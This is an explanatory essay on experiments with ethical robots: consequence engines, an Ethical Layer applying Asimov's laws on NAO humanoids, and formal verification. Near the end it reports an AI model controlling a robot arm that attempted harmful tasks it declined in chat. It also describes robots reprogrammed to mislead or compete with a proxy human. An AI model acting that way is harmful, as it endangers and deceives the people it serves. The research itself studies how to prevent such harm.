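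### Thirty simulations every half second

Four moves are enough for an example, but a robot in an arena can go in many more directions. How many it can try depends on the speed of the simulator. Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, and each cycle lasted half a second:

600 × 0.5 s = 300 s of simulated time per cycle

The experimenters set the look-ahead time, the period for which each action runs in the simulator, to 10 seconds. That left room for 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions. Doubling the look-ahead time would have halved the number of actions to 15.

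In ten seconds H covered 0.7 m and A could cover at most 1 m, so A could respond to a danger about one metre away. (These distances correspond to 0.07 and 0.1 m/s. The paper also lists a maximum speed of 1.0 m/s, which must be a slip.)

Each action was to drive towards one point on the floor. The experimenters laid a grid of 6 × 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and A's goal, which used up the 30 simulations. Some of the points were inside the hole. A grid with the same spacing over the whole arena would have had roughly a hundred points, too many for the laptop to simulate in half a second. This version of the engine evaluated only the 30 actions its designers had given it, although Dennis and Fisher describe it as evaluating all possible actions.

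The experimenters could not write out a table by hand for 30 actions in constantly changing positions, so they calculated the scores with *potential functions*. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, much as a map gives every point a height, and the robot is steered towards lower values. One function sloped down towards A's goal and replaced the robot's column in the table. A second, stronger function applied only when the simulation predicted danger for another robot, and it favoured points that would bring A closer to that robot. The engine added the two functions together at each of the 30 points, and then the rule took account of the predicted danger to everyone, as in the person's column.

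In the table, the robot finds that it should move right only by simulating the move and seeing that the person survives. In the arena, the second function also gave A a built-in tendency to approach whoever was in danger, so the rescue was less of a discovery than in the table. Winfield and colleagues write that this function was not strictly necessary but made A react significantly faster. They report no trials without it, so it is hard to tell how well A would have done on prediction alone. The function also goes further than the engine Winfield described for Robohub, which only rules out actions.

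### One robot in danger

In the first trial, A was alone, and the experimenters chose its start and goal so that the direct route between them ran through the hole. The engine penalised the actions that would take A into the hole, and A went around it in every run.

The second trial added H, which headed straight for the hole from the lower centre of the arena. In the run described above, A began on its usual path, turned aside at about 4 seconds and intercepted H at 5.6 seconds. H was out of danger by 9.4 seconds, and A reached its goal at 14.8 seconds. A diverted H in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

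A managed this by simply assuming that H would keep its current heading and speed. The real H did not travel in a perfectly straight line, but the tracking system corrected the simulation every half second, so the errors had no time to build up. They also shrank as A approached, because A then had to predict only the next second or two of H's path. The difference between simulated and real behaviour, called the reality gap, was therefore smallest when A had to be in the right place.

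Winfield believes this trial was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. Arkin's governor is older, but the unmanned aircraft in its cemetery run was simulated. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that he expected none for some years.

### Two robots in danger

After two successful trials, the group began writing the paper, but Winfield recalls on his blog that they felt it needed more than a report that the robot worked. They added a second proxy human, H2, and left A's program unchanged. Both proxy humans started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it, so A would detect the danger to each at about the same time.

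In 33 runs, A rescued one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. Winfield noticed in the videos that when A saved neither, it had clearly had time to save one. It had lost too much time by setting off towards one robot and then turning towards the other, which he calls dithering.

In one such run, A detected danger to both robots at 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. The engine ran about ten times in between, and each time it could reverse its previous choice. By 14.8 seconds A had turned back towards its goal, which it reached at 21.2 seconds.

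Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, trace the indecision to A's lack of memory. Each cycle starts afresh, so the engine has no record that A is already on its way to H. If H and H2 are in almost equal danger, a small change in any robot's position can reverse A's choice. The group had found in the second trial that constant updating made up for the simulator's errors, but in the third it also stopped A from completing a rescue it had begun.

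A saved any robots at all because physical robots are never identical, and the experimenters could not start them in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the engine predicted danger to one robot a cycle before it predicted danger to the other. A set off towards the first, and once that robot was safe, the situation was the same as in the second trial. If there was enough time left, A could rescue the other one too. Winfield and colleagues call these differences noise and credit them with breaking the symmetry of the dilemma.

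The figure of 58% thus depends as much on the set-up as on A's ethics. With the same rule, A might have failed more often if the robots had been arranged more precisely, or less often if they had been arranged more loosely. The double rescues were also a matter of luck, because each action the engine simulated had only one destination, so going to H and then to H2 was never an option.

### Why the group added no tie-breaking rule

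Winfield and colleagues could have added a line of code to decide which robot A should save when both were in equal danger. They chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. Winfield adds that they also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

The second reason is sound for an experiment. The first holds for rules that favour one kind of person, such as a child over an adult, because an engineer has no special authority to choose them. But A could have stopped dithering without such a rule, by picking a robot at random and sticking with it. One reader of the blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two equal harms chooses at random and sticks to its choice. Ethicists can debate whether a random choice is fair to the person who loses, but few would prefer a procedure that lets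 both people fall. Leaving out a tie-breaking rule also had moral consequences, because the engineers' design then determined how often nobody was saved.

In their 2015 slides, Winfield and colleagues consider making A remember its first decision and stick to it, but reject this as "just as bad". That seems too harsh, because A had time to save one robot in the 14 runs where it saved neither, so sticking to its first decision would probably have helped. Their worry makes more sense outside the arena, where the first person might stop on her own while the second kept walking. A robot could deal with both problems by changing course only when the new choice is better by some margin. Someone would have to set that margin, but it would not favour one person over another.

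### Through a crowded corridor

The earlier trials involved at most three robots, and the proxy humans did little except drive towards the hole. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) tested the engine in a busier place. It left out the ethical rule and examined only whether a robot could keep itself safe among other moving robots. Designers usually make a robot safe by listing the possible hazards in advance, which becomes very difficult in places full of people. Blum, Winfield and Hafner wanted the robot to identify hazards while it was running.

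One e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide. Five other e-pucks, again acting as proxy humans, started at random positions, drove in straight lines at slightly different speeds and turned away from obstacles. An action counted as dangerous if it would bring the robot within 22 cm of any of them. The simulator ran the same control program as the real robots, so it could predict that one of them would turn at a wall, or that two would meet and veer into the robot's path.

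The grid for this experiment had 6 × 3 points. The engine scored each point by the progress it offered towards the far end, then subtracted a very large penalty if the simulation predicted danger. To save computing time, the engine ignored any destination or other robot outside an "attention area" around its own robot. This area extended less far behind the robot than in front, since the robot was moving away from whatever was behind it.

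The look-ahead time now varied between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action was safe in simulation, the engine simulated it 50% further ahead the next time. If the action was dangerous, the engine cut the time by 20% and immediately reran the simulation. For example, after finding an action safe over 10 seconds, the engine would simulate it over 15 seconds in the next cycle, then over 12 if the 15-second run predicted danger. Looking as far ahead as possible is a poor strategy, even with unlimited computing power, because prediction errors grow with time. In a crowd, almost every path also leads to a close encounter eventually, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would find no safe action and stay where it was.

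For comparison, the same journey was also made by a robot without an engine, which drove straight for the far end and avoided obstacles with its infrared sensors. Each pair of runs began from the same positions. Blum and his colleagues repeated the comparison 54 times with physical robots and 88 times purely in simulation. The averages were:

| | Physical, no engine | Physical, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
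|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Journey time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The physical robot with the engine spent far less time close to others, but it travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. In Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), Winfield treats the remaining danger as zero. It was close to zero for the simulated robots, but not for the physical ones.

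The difference between 0.3% and 2.0% gives some idea of the reality gap. In the simulated runs, the same program predicted and produced the robots' movements, an advantage that is impossible with physical robots. Blum and colleagues also measured the gap directly by letting six e-pucks drive around for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the simulator's predictions. Most of the error came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were about 3° out of line with the arena. The simulator itself was very accurate for these robots, which is less surprising given that it contained their control program. No such program is available for pedestrians. Blum and colleagues reply that simple models can sometimes describe how people move, for instance on a pavement or in a panic, but they tested none on people.

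The robot with the engine also had an advantage unrelated to simulation, because it received the others' positions from the tracking system. The robot without an engine could detect others only when they were a few centimetres away, and the experimenters had deliberately set the 22 cm limit well beyond that range. It avoided collisions but could not keep the larger distance. Some of the success of the robot with the engine may be due to detecting others from further away. A fairer test would have given the same tracking data to a robot that reacted to nearby robots without simulating anything.

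In a follow-up experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that they passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned the same way at the same moment and blocked each other, like two people meeting on a pavement, before passing safely. Each engine had predicted that the other robot would continue in a straight line, because its model of that robot did not include a consequence engine.

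## How did a humanoid robot weigh orders against harm?

The e-pucks took no orders, so the experiments with them left out Asimov's second law, which requires a robot to obey people unless this would conflict with the first. The third law requires a robot to protect itself unless this would conflict with the first two. Vanderelst and Winfield tested all three laws on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall that can walk, speak and recognise speech. Their robot obeyed an order that sent it into danger, but it put off an order when it had to stop a second robot from walking into danger.

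Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, writes that e-pucks are not ideal for research on how people and robots interact. E-pucks have almost nothing in common with humanoid NAO robots, so Vanderelst, the project's postdoctoral researcher, rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, the preprint of their 2017 paper, call the new version an Ethical Layer. Most robot controllers can be described as three layers. The first sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, the second breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the third turns the tasks into movements. The Ethical Layer is a fourth layer that simulates the robot's options and can override the robot's choice.

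The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and contained two small tables, A and B, as destinations. The experimenters designated one as dangerous. One NAO was the proxy human and the other, the rescuer, had the Ethical Layer. As with the e-pucks, overhead cameras supplied both robots' positions. The proxy human could speak one of two orders, "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the order replaced whatever destination the rescuer already had.

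The rescuer walked at up to 0.08 m/s and the proxy human at 0.03 m/s, which gave the rescuer time to get in front of it. The layer ran about once a second, so a person walking at 1 m/s would cross the arena in about three cycles.

### From a gaze to five destinations

In each cycle, the rescuer first worked out where the proxy human was going by comparing the direction of its gaze with the direction of each table. It assumed that the table closer to the line of gaze was the goal. This was safe in the arena, because the experimenters had programmed both robots to turn their heads towards their destinations, but people often look at something else while they walk. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a later robot that considers a person's possible intentions towards the objects the robot can see, and turns them into actions it can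 simulate.

The rescuer then listed up to five places it could go: the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the straight line from the proxy human to its supposed goal, where the rescuer could stand in the way. If the proxy human was standing still, the list contained only the tables. In the journal version, the rescuer also discarded any place it could not reach before the proxy human did. The rescuer could speak, but its options did not include calling out a warning.

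Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list by citing research on how people switch strategies, where the best-fitting model was one in which people evaluate no more than two or three strategies at a time. This finding suggests that a short list can be enough if it contains the right options, but it is weak support here because the designers had to know in advance that blocking someone's path was the right kind of option.

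For each destination, the layer extended both robots' paths in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within 0.5 m of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because their obstacle avoidance halted them at that distance. Otherwise, it predicted that both would reach their destinations. The simulation returned both robots' final positions.

### How a distance became a score

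The layer converted each robot's final distance from the dangerous table, d, into a safety score:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, the score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.97 at 60 cm. The curve is steep near the table and almost flat further away, so moving someone from 2 m to 3 m away barely raises the score. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values led to similar behaviour.

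The evaluation rule in the preprint combines the two robots' scores as follows:

- If nobody has given an order and the proxy human's score is above 0.75, the option's total is the proxy human's score plus the rescuer's.
- In all other cases, the total is the proxy human's score alone.

A score of 0.75 marks the boundary of danger. To find where it lies on the floor, set q to 0.75:

1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)) = 1 / 0.75

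exp(−10(d − 0.25)) = 1/3

d = 0.25 + (ln 3) / 10 ≈ 0.36 m

The proxy human thus counted as being in danger if the layer predicted that it would finish within about 36 cm of the table.

When there is no order, this rule guarantees that the first law outranks the third. An option that endangers the proxy human can score at most 0.75, and an option that keeps it safe always scores higher, however badly the rescuer fares. So the rescuer's safety can only affect the choice among options that are safe for the proxy human. The e-puck rule had needed an extra step to guarantee this ranking.

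Finally, the layer subtracted the lowest total from the highest. If the difference was more than 0.2, it sent the rescuer to the destination with the highest total. Otherwise, it did not intervene. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) reused the safety function in a robot that became competitive or aggressive when they changed one line of its code.

### A rescue that conflicts with an order

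Suppose that table A is dangerous and the proxy human is walking towards it, having just ordered the rescuer to go to table B, 1.5 m away from A. One of the points on the proxy human's path is 0.3 m short of A, and the rescuer can get there in time. If it does, the proxy human will stop 0.5 m away from it, which is 0.8 m from the table. Suppose also that the rescuer is too far away to use the other two points. The layer has three options to compare:

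| Rescuer's destination | Proxy human's distance from A | Proxy human's score | Rescuer's distance from A | Rescuer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table B, as ordered | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.5 m | 1.00 |
| Point on the path | 0.8 m | 0.996 | 0.3 m | 0.62 |
| Table A | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0 m | 0.08 |

Because there is an order, only the proxy human's scores count. The highest is 0.996 and the lowest is 0.08. The difference is about 0.92, well over 0.2, so the rescuer abandons its walk to B and blocks the path.

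Once the proxy human has stopped, its score no longer depends on where the rescuer goes. The difference falls below 0.2, the layer stops intervening, and the rescuer continues to B as ordered.

With the same numbers, if the best option would make the proxy human completely safe, with a score of 1, the layer overrides an order only if the worst option scores below 0.8. That score corresponds to a distance of about 39 cm from the danger. In this set-up, the robot would carry out a person's order if she would end up 45 cm from the danger, but block her path if she would end up 30 cm from it.

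Without the order, the layer would add the rescuer's score wherever the proxy human is safe. The totals would be 0.08 for table B, 1.62 for the point on the path and 1.00 for table A. The rescuer would still choose the point on the path, but by a wider margin over table A, because that point is also much safer for the rescuer.

### The four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield designed one experiment for self-preservation and one for each pair of laws that could conflict. They used the same code throughout, changing only the robots' destinations, the order given and which table was dangerous. In all four experiments, the rescuer was heading for table B at the start.

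| Experiment | Proxy human | Dangerous table | What the rescuer did | What it was meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Stands still, gives no order | B | Went to A instead | The robot protects itself (law 3) |
| 2. Obedience | Stands still, orders it to B | B | Went to B | Obedience outranks self-preservation (law 2 over law 3) |
| 3. Human safety | Walks to A, gives no order | A | Blocked the path, then went to B | Human safety outranks self-preservation (law 1 over law 3) |
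| 4. Safety against an order | Walks to A, orders it to B | A | Blocked the path, then went to B | Human safety outranks obedience (law 1 over law 2) |

Vanderelst and Winfield report five trials of the first experiment and present the others in the same format. They show the results as paths across the floor rather than success rates. Five trials are enough to show that the program runs on physical robots as intended, but too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail.

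In a variant of the fourth experiment, table B was dangerous and table A was safe. The proxy human walked to A and ordered the rescuer to B, and the rescuer went. This control shows that the rescuer did not simply ignore orders whenever the proxy human was moving.

The conflict in the fourth experiment was mild, since the rescuer kept the proxy human safe first and then carried out its order. A harder case would be a person ordering the robot to let her pass. The rescuer could not have received that order because it recognized only two sentences.

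Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws because the laws were written for robots and are well known. They do not claim that robots should follow these laws, and they expect different uses to need different rules. The second experiment is a good reason for caution about Asimov's laws, since the robot walked into danger on someone's order and nobody benefited.

### Obedience without a score

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the engine as evaluating whether the state of the world or the robot violated any of the three laws. This overstates what the layer had to reason with. In the preprint's version, the layer doesn't represent an order as something to be obeyed or score an option higher for carrying one out.

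In the second experiment, the order changed the rescuer's destination to B before the layer did anything. The order's only effect on the layer was to remove the rescuer's own safety from the totals. Since the proxy human was standing still, A and B then had the same total, so the layer let the rescuer obey. In the first experiment, without an order, B scored about 1.08 and A about 2, so the layer intervened.

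The journal version does give orders a value. It assumes that the proxy human prefers the rescuer to follow its orders, so the simulation scores obedience as a second outcome alongside safety: 1 if the rescuer carries out the order, −1 if it disregards the order and 0 if there is no order. The layer ignores this value whenever the proxy human's safety score is 0.75 or less. Treating obedience as a predicted consequence for the human fits a consequentialist robot better. It also required the designers to decide how much a followed order is worth compared with the robot's survival.

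The journal version also describes the 0.2 margin differently, as the minimum by which the best option must beat the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield say this prevented needless switching caused by noise. The preprint's comparison with the worst option would not prevent such switching, because two almost equally good rescues could both be far better than doing nothing.

### Geometry instead of physics

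Vanderelst and Winfield call their simulation low-fidelity, and it was much simpler than the one in the e-puck experiments, which used an existing robot simulator. The NAO's layer drew two straight lines and checked how close together the robots would come. It had no physics engine, so it did not model friction, balance, momentum or turning time, and it could not predict that a robot would fall over.

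The architecture would allow a more detailed simulator, and in the preprint Vanderelst and Winfield also mention predicting outcomes from stored associations instead of simulating them. They wanted enough detail to tell the options apart while leaving time to check several. Predicting straight-line paths was enough for two slow robots on an empty floor, especially as the layer could correct its predictions every second.

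According to both papers, collision detection stopped the physical robots within 0.5 m of each other or of their destination. The simulation included only the first kind of stop, so its unobstructed robots went all the way to the table. A physical proxy human would have stopped about half a metre short, where its safety score would be 0.92, so by the layer's own standard it was never going to be in danger. This doesn't undermine the test of priorities, because the experimenters could have called any place dangerous. But it shows that a simulation can produce the intended behaviour while wrongly predicting where a robot will end up.

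As with the e-pucks, the rescue depended on how the proxy human reacted to an obstacle. In the early runs that Winfield describes, the proxy stopped, and the rescuer resumed its own journey. A real person might start walking again once the robot had left.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the straight-line paths in a successor to the Ethical Layer, but added two low-priority preferences to make up for what such paths leave out. When the proxy human was far from danger, the robot preferred to reach the meeting point early, in case the predicted paths or times were wrong. When the proxy human was close to danger, the robot preferred a shorter walk, because every step carried some risk of falling.

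### Two people in danger again

Vanderelst and Winfield also repeated the e-puck dilemma. They made both tables dangerous and sent a proxy human to each, but left the layer unchanged. The layer added the two proxy humans' safety scores and chose the single destination with the best result.

When one proxy human walked faster than the other, the rescuer saved the slower one. Suppose it could stop the slower one 0.8 m from danger but the faster one only 0.4 m from danger. Whichever it saved, the other would reach a table and score 0.08:

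Save the slower: 0.996 + 0.08 ≈ 1.07

Save the faster: 0.82 + 0.08 ≈ 0.89

Both rescues would succeed by the layer's standard, since 0.4 m is outside the 0.36 m boundary. The layer still ranks the slower one higher because that rescue would leave a larger margin.

Vanderelst and Winfield did not foresee this and write that it could be regarded as unethical. They would have preferred the robot to save whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other person. Their criticism is right if there is time for both rescues, because the slower person can wait. If there is time for only one, choosing the person the robot is more likely to reach is easier to defend. Like the e-puck engine, the layer never evaluated a sequence of two rescues, so it could not distinguish these cases.

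In ten further runs, both proxy humans were set to the same speed. Small random differences remained, and the rescuer still tried to save the slower one. Chance therefore determined which proxy human the formula favoured, whereas in the e-puck trials it had determined which robot the engine detected first.

### Robots that take orders now

Researchers have continued to study when robots should disobey. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for refusals. One simple policy in it refuses any command whose estimated risk is above a fixed threshold. This resembles the NAO's rule, except that the policy estimates the risk of the command itself, while the NAO reacted to a danger unrelated to its order. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, describes the position that robots should sometimes reject directives as well established.

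Some robots now take their orders through general-purpose AI models, which can recognise far more kinds of harm than a check of distance from a table can, but do not reliably act on what they recognise. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gave a model control of a robot arm and hazardous instructions involving vitamins, a cat or a knife. The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The other attempts failed because of the limits of the model's control and the low-cost arm. When the researchers showed the model the same camera images before it moved and asked about the instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones used for comparison.

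Fifteen trials is a small sample, but *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) also concludes that refusals in text do not carry over to robot control, based on 864 trials of unsafe tasks on a physical two-armed robot. In the 15-trial experiment, the model mentioned the harm in only 3 of its 464 calls while controlling the arm, each time in the first call of a trial. The NAO's layer could detect only one kind of harm, but it checked for that harm about once a second while the robot was walking.

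## Does logic return when the predicted outcomes are judged?

The NAO's layer predicted where both robots would stop and then judged those positions. Only the prediction is simulation. A simulator can predict that a person will be at the bottom of a hole, but its output doesn't indicate that this is worse than her standing beside it. A separate step has to rank the outcomes, and in Winfield's robots that step was a short if-then rule or some arithmetic.

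Some of the same engineers later replaced the arithmetic for judging outcomes with logic, because they wanted to prove that a robot chooses as its designers intended. Deduction therefore returned, but for an easier job than predicting outcomes, which simulation had taken over. A program that only ranks predicted outcomes doesn't need frame axioms to carry facts from one situation to the next.

### A filter instead of a formula

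In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, worked with Winfield to rebuild the e-puck engine as a declarative program. Such a program specifies what counts as a correct answer and leaves an interpreter to work out the steps. The simulator stays outside the program and returns a list of outcomes for each action. Each outcome pairs an actor with an event, such as ⟨human, hole⟩.

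The engineer supplies the evaluation rule in two parts. A severity map gives each kind of event a number, such as the earlier 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. A precedence order lists whose outcomes come first, in this case humans and then robots. If S(h, a) is the total severity for actor h when the robot takes action a, the program keeps these actions from a set A:

keep(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

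The function keep(h, A) selects the actions in A that are least bad for h. It starts with the first actor in the order and passes the remaining actions on to the next, so the robot may choose from keep(robot, keep(human, A)).

The filter closes the gap that could let the original if-then rule send the robot into the hole. In that example, the person stood well clear of the hole, on the robot's right:

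| Robot's move | Severity for person | Kept after first filter? | Severity for robot | Kept after second filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Straight ahead | 0 | Yes | 10 | No |
| Ahead right | 4 | No | – | – |
| Stand still | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The second filter removes the move into the hole, and the robot then takes whichever of the remaining two brings it closer to its goal.

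The program compares the severity of outcomes for humans first and considers the robot's own outcome only to break a tie, so this robot would fall into a hole to avoid bumping into someone. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their language cannot express that a robot may move too close to a person if it would otherwise be destroyed. When several humans are affected, the program adds the severities together. With the numbers above, three collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so the robot would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. The program also gives an event the same severity in every context, which its designers consider too simple for a robot at home, where a person's privacy may conflict with a duty to report something.

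### What the proofs cover

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield tested the program with a model checker, which tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a 5 × 5 grid. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two simulated humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

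The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not prove that the humans never fall, because sometimes they do. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human, so the robot would fall in before reaching them. The researchers therefore tried a weaker property: if the robot believes that H1 is in danger and that there is a safe path to H1, it never comes to believe that H1 has fallen in. This property held, as did the equivalent one for H2.

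Both properties hold, which is odd because a robot that finds both humans in danger should have to choose between them. They both hold because of the robot's first move. The robot could not detect any danger until a human had taken a step, and by then it had already gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Whenever both humans were in danger after that, the hole was between the robot and H2. The robot had no safe path to H2, so the property for H2 held without a rescue.

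Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never falls, but H2 falls with a probability of 0.71875, even though the robot satisfies the property proved for H2. At least one human therefore always survives on the grid, and both survive in 28% of runs. The physical e-pucks saved at least one proxy human in 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results differ mainly because the simulated robot can cross the whole grid in one step.

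The researchers then checked the engine without the grid. A test program gave it four unnamed actions and attached to each any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The model checker went through them all and proved that the engine never selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole unless every other action is predicted to do the same. It also proved that the engine never selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole unless every other action would either do the same or make a human fall or collide.

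These theorems take the simulator's predictions as given. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will be safe, the engine can choose an action that lets her fall, and the theorems remain true. Leaving the simulator out of the proofs is sensible, provided that someone tests it separately.

A proof that the engine follows its priorities also doesn't show that those priorities are right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one way to test whether they are, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. If the rules are written down, experts can also object to them before anyone builds the robot. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), academic experts assessed whether each rule for a care robot was understandable, complete and correct, and whether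 any rules were missing. One expert proposed splitting a rule in two to give the user more autonomy.

### A reasoner that can ask for more options

Four years after the grid proofs, Bremner and colleagues, who included Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, used logic to judge predicted outcomes on a physical robot. They argue that ethical reasoning in robots should be proactive, transparent and verifiable. To be proactive, the ethical layer must be able to generate options itself, because a veto doesn't help when every option the controller proposes would let someone come to harm. Transparency lets people check whether a robot's reasons match their own values, and helps investigators after an accident. Engineers already demand verification where safety is at stake, and Bremner and colleagues see no reason to demand less for other values that a community considers important.

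Their earlier NAO layer did poorly on the last two counts because it reduced each option to a single number. That number is hard to explain, and it can take endless values, which gives a model checker too many cases to explore. The new layer keeps the simulation but passes its results to a belief-desire-intention (BDI) reasoner. A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing), and logical rules determine what it does. The reasoner in the new layer used beliefs and rules but had no goals of its own.

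In each cycle, the simulator first runs the options that the robot's controller proposes. In the experiments, these were walking to object A or object B. If every option would leave the proxy human too close to danger, the reasoner adds the belief that it needs new options. That belief triggers a planner, which suggests three points on the proxy human's path, and the simulator runs these too. The reasoner then compares all five options in pairs, first by the proxy human's distance from danger, then by whether the robot carries out an order, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. It moves to the next criterion only if two options tie, which happens when both are good enough.

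In one run, A was dangerous, the proxy human was walking towards it, and "good enough" meant at least 1.5 m from danger. Going to A, going to B or waiting at the last of the three points would all have let the proxy human come closer than that. The other two points were both good enough, so they tied. The robot had no order to follow, so it chose the point that was safer for itself. The beliefs, measurements and comparisons behind each decision were logged by a recorder that the researchers call an ethical black box, after flight recorders. An investigator could use this log to reconstruct the choice step by step, including the use of the 1.5 m threshold, and setting that threshold is itself a moral decision.

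Bremner and colleagues repeated the four earlier NAO experiments and added a fifth. For each, they present one trial as typical of several. The robot kept to the same priorities, but this time the conflict between safety and an order ended with the robot in danger. The proxy human was heading for the dangerous object and had ordered the robot to go there too, so the robot blocked the proxy's path and then obeyed the order.

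The fifth experiment switched on a preference for reaching the meeting point early. The robot chose a point closer to the danger and met the proxy human head-on. In earlier runs, errors in the predicted walking times had made it approach from the side. The researchers had also lowered the danger threshold to 1 m because the arena was small. Without that change, the robot would have chosen between the two points based on its own safety before considering waiting time, so the new preference alone does not explain the improvement.

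They then had a model checker verify one property for each of Asimov's three laws. With two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three options, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. Each proof then took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states.

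Bremner and colleagues consider three options sufficient for model checking because the planner generates three, but in the rescue experiments the reasoner compared those three and two more from the controller. The result probably extends to five options, since the reasoner compares them in pairs, but the model checking did not establish this. Their claim to have built the first formally verified ethical robot therefore applies only to one module's choices in a simple laboratory test. They verified neither the simulator nor the planner. The planner relied on a rule of thumb designed for this arena, and they concede that the rule would not generalise well.

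### One judge, several kinds of evidence

A logical judge can use facts regardless of their source. Dennis and Fisher use this in their 2018 proposal for a single "ethical arbiter" that receives evidence from several specialised reasoners. Each reasoner assesses one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and translates its findings into logical statements or equations. The arbiter weighs these and returns a verdict to the robot. Arkin's governor already had these two stages, but with one source of evidence. In Dennis and Fisher's design, a consequence engine's simulator would be one of several sources, used to assess physical safety but not, for example, threats to a person's autonomy.

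Dennis and Fisher's example of a robot in a smoker's home illustrates why. People are generally free to smoke at home, but society makes some effort to ensure they know the risks. Dennis and Fisher suggest the robot might confirm that the owner knows them, and from then on leave her alone. The robot's decision depends on what she knows, which it finds out by asking her.

The design also separates the engineering problems. A reasoner that predicts collisions has to work in a fraction of a second, while one that advises a committee can take minutes. Engineers can verify the arbiter without verifying every source, which is useful because the rules alone are easy to get wrong. In GENETH, a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns its principle from ethicists' judgements, even a fairly simple case study divided the possible choices into 13 regions.

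Dennis and Fisher do not claim that their architecture solves any of these problems. They observe that researchers have hardly explored how a robot should gather such varied evidence, and that the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods or received the facts in advance. An arbiter makes the judgement more orderly, but most of the difficulty lies in supplying it with evidence.

### The same predictions, put to other uses

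*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, by Vanderelst and Winfield, shows how much a robot's actions depend on its evaluation rule. The experiments were based on the shell game, a swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A NAO robot acting as an assistant knew which was right, but the proxy human did not. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. In its simulations, the proxy human went wherever the assistant pointed.

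The program scored each robot's predicted position with the safety function from the earlier NAO experiments, using the wrong button in place of the dangerous table. This gave a score qₕ for the proxy human and qᵣ for the assistant. One line of code then determined what the assistant was trying to achieve:

| Assistant | Value of an option | If the proxy human heads for the right button | If it heads for the wrong button |
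|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | qₕ | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | qᵣ | Goes to the right button and blocks the proxy human | Goes to the right button and lets the proxy human go wrong |
| Aggressive | −qₕ | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The ethical and aggressive assistants both predict that the proxy human will follow their advice, and the ethical one uses this prediction to help while the aggressive one uses it to mislead. Nothing in the simulator favours helping over misleading. A better model of people would make both assistants more effective, so better predictions alone do not make a robot more ethical.

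Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic between versions of the paper. In the 2016 preprint, they advocated ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. In the published version, they express serious doubts about building ethical decisions into robots such as driverless cars. A manufacturer might insert unethical behaviour to exploit customers, or a user might choose dangerous settings. Worst of all, a hacker might alter the rules of a whole fleet. They consider explicitly ethical robots uniquely vulnerable to this because a few rules govern their behaviour.

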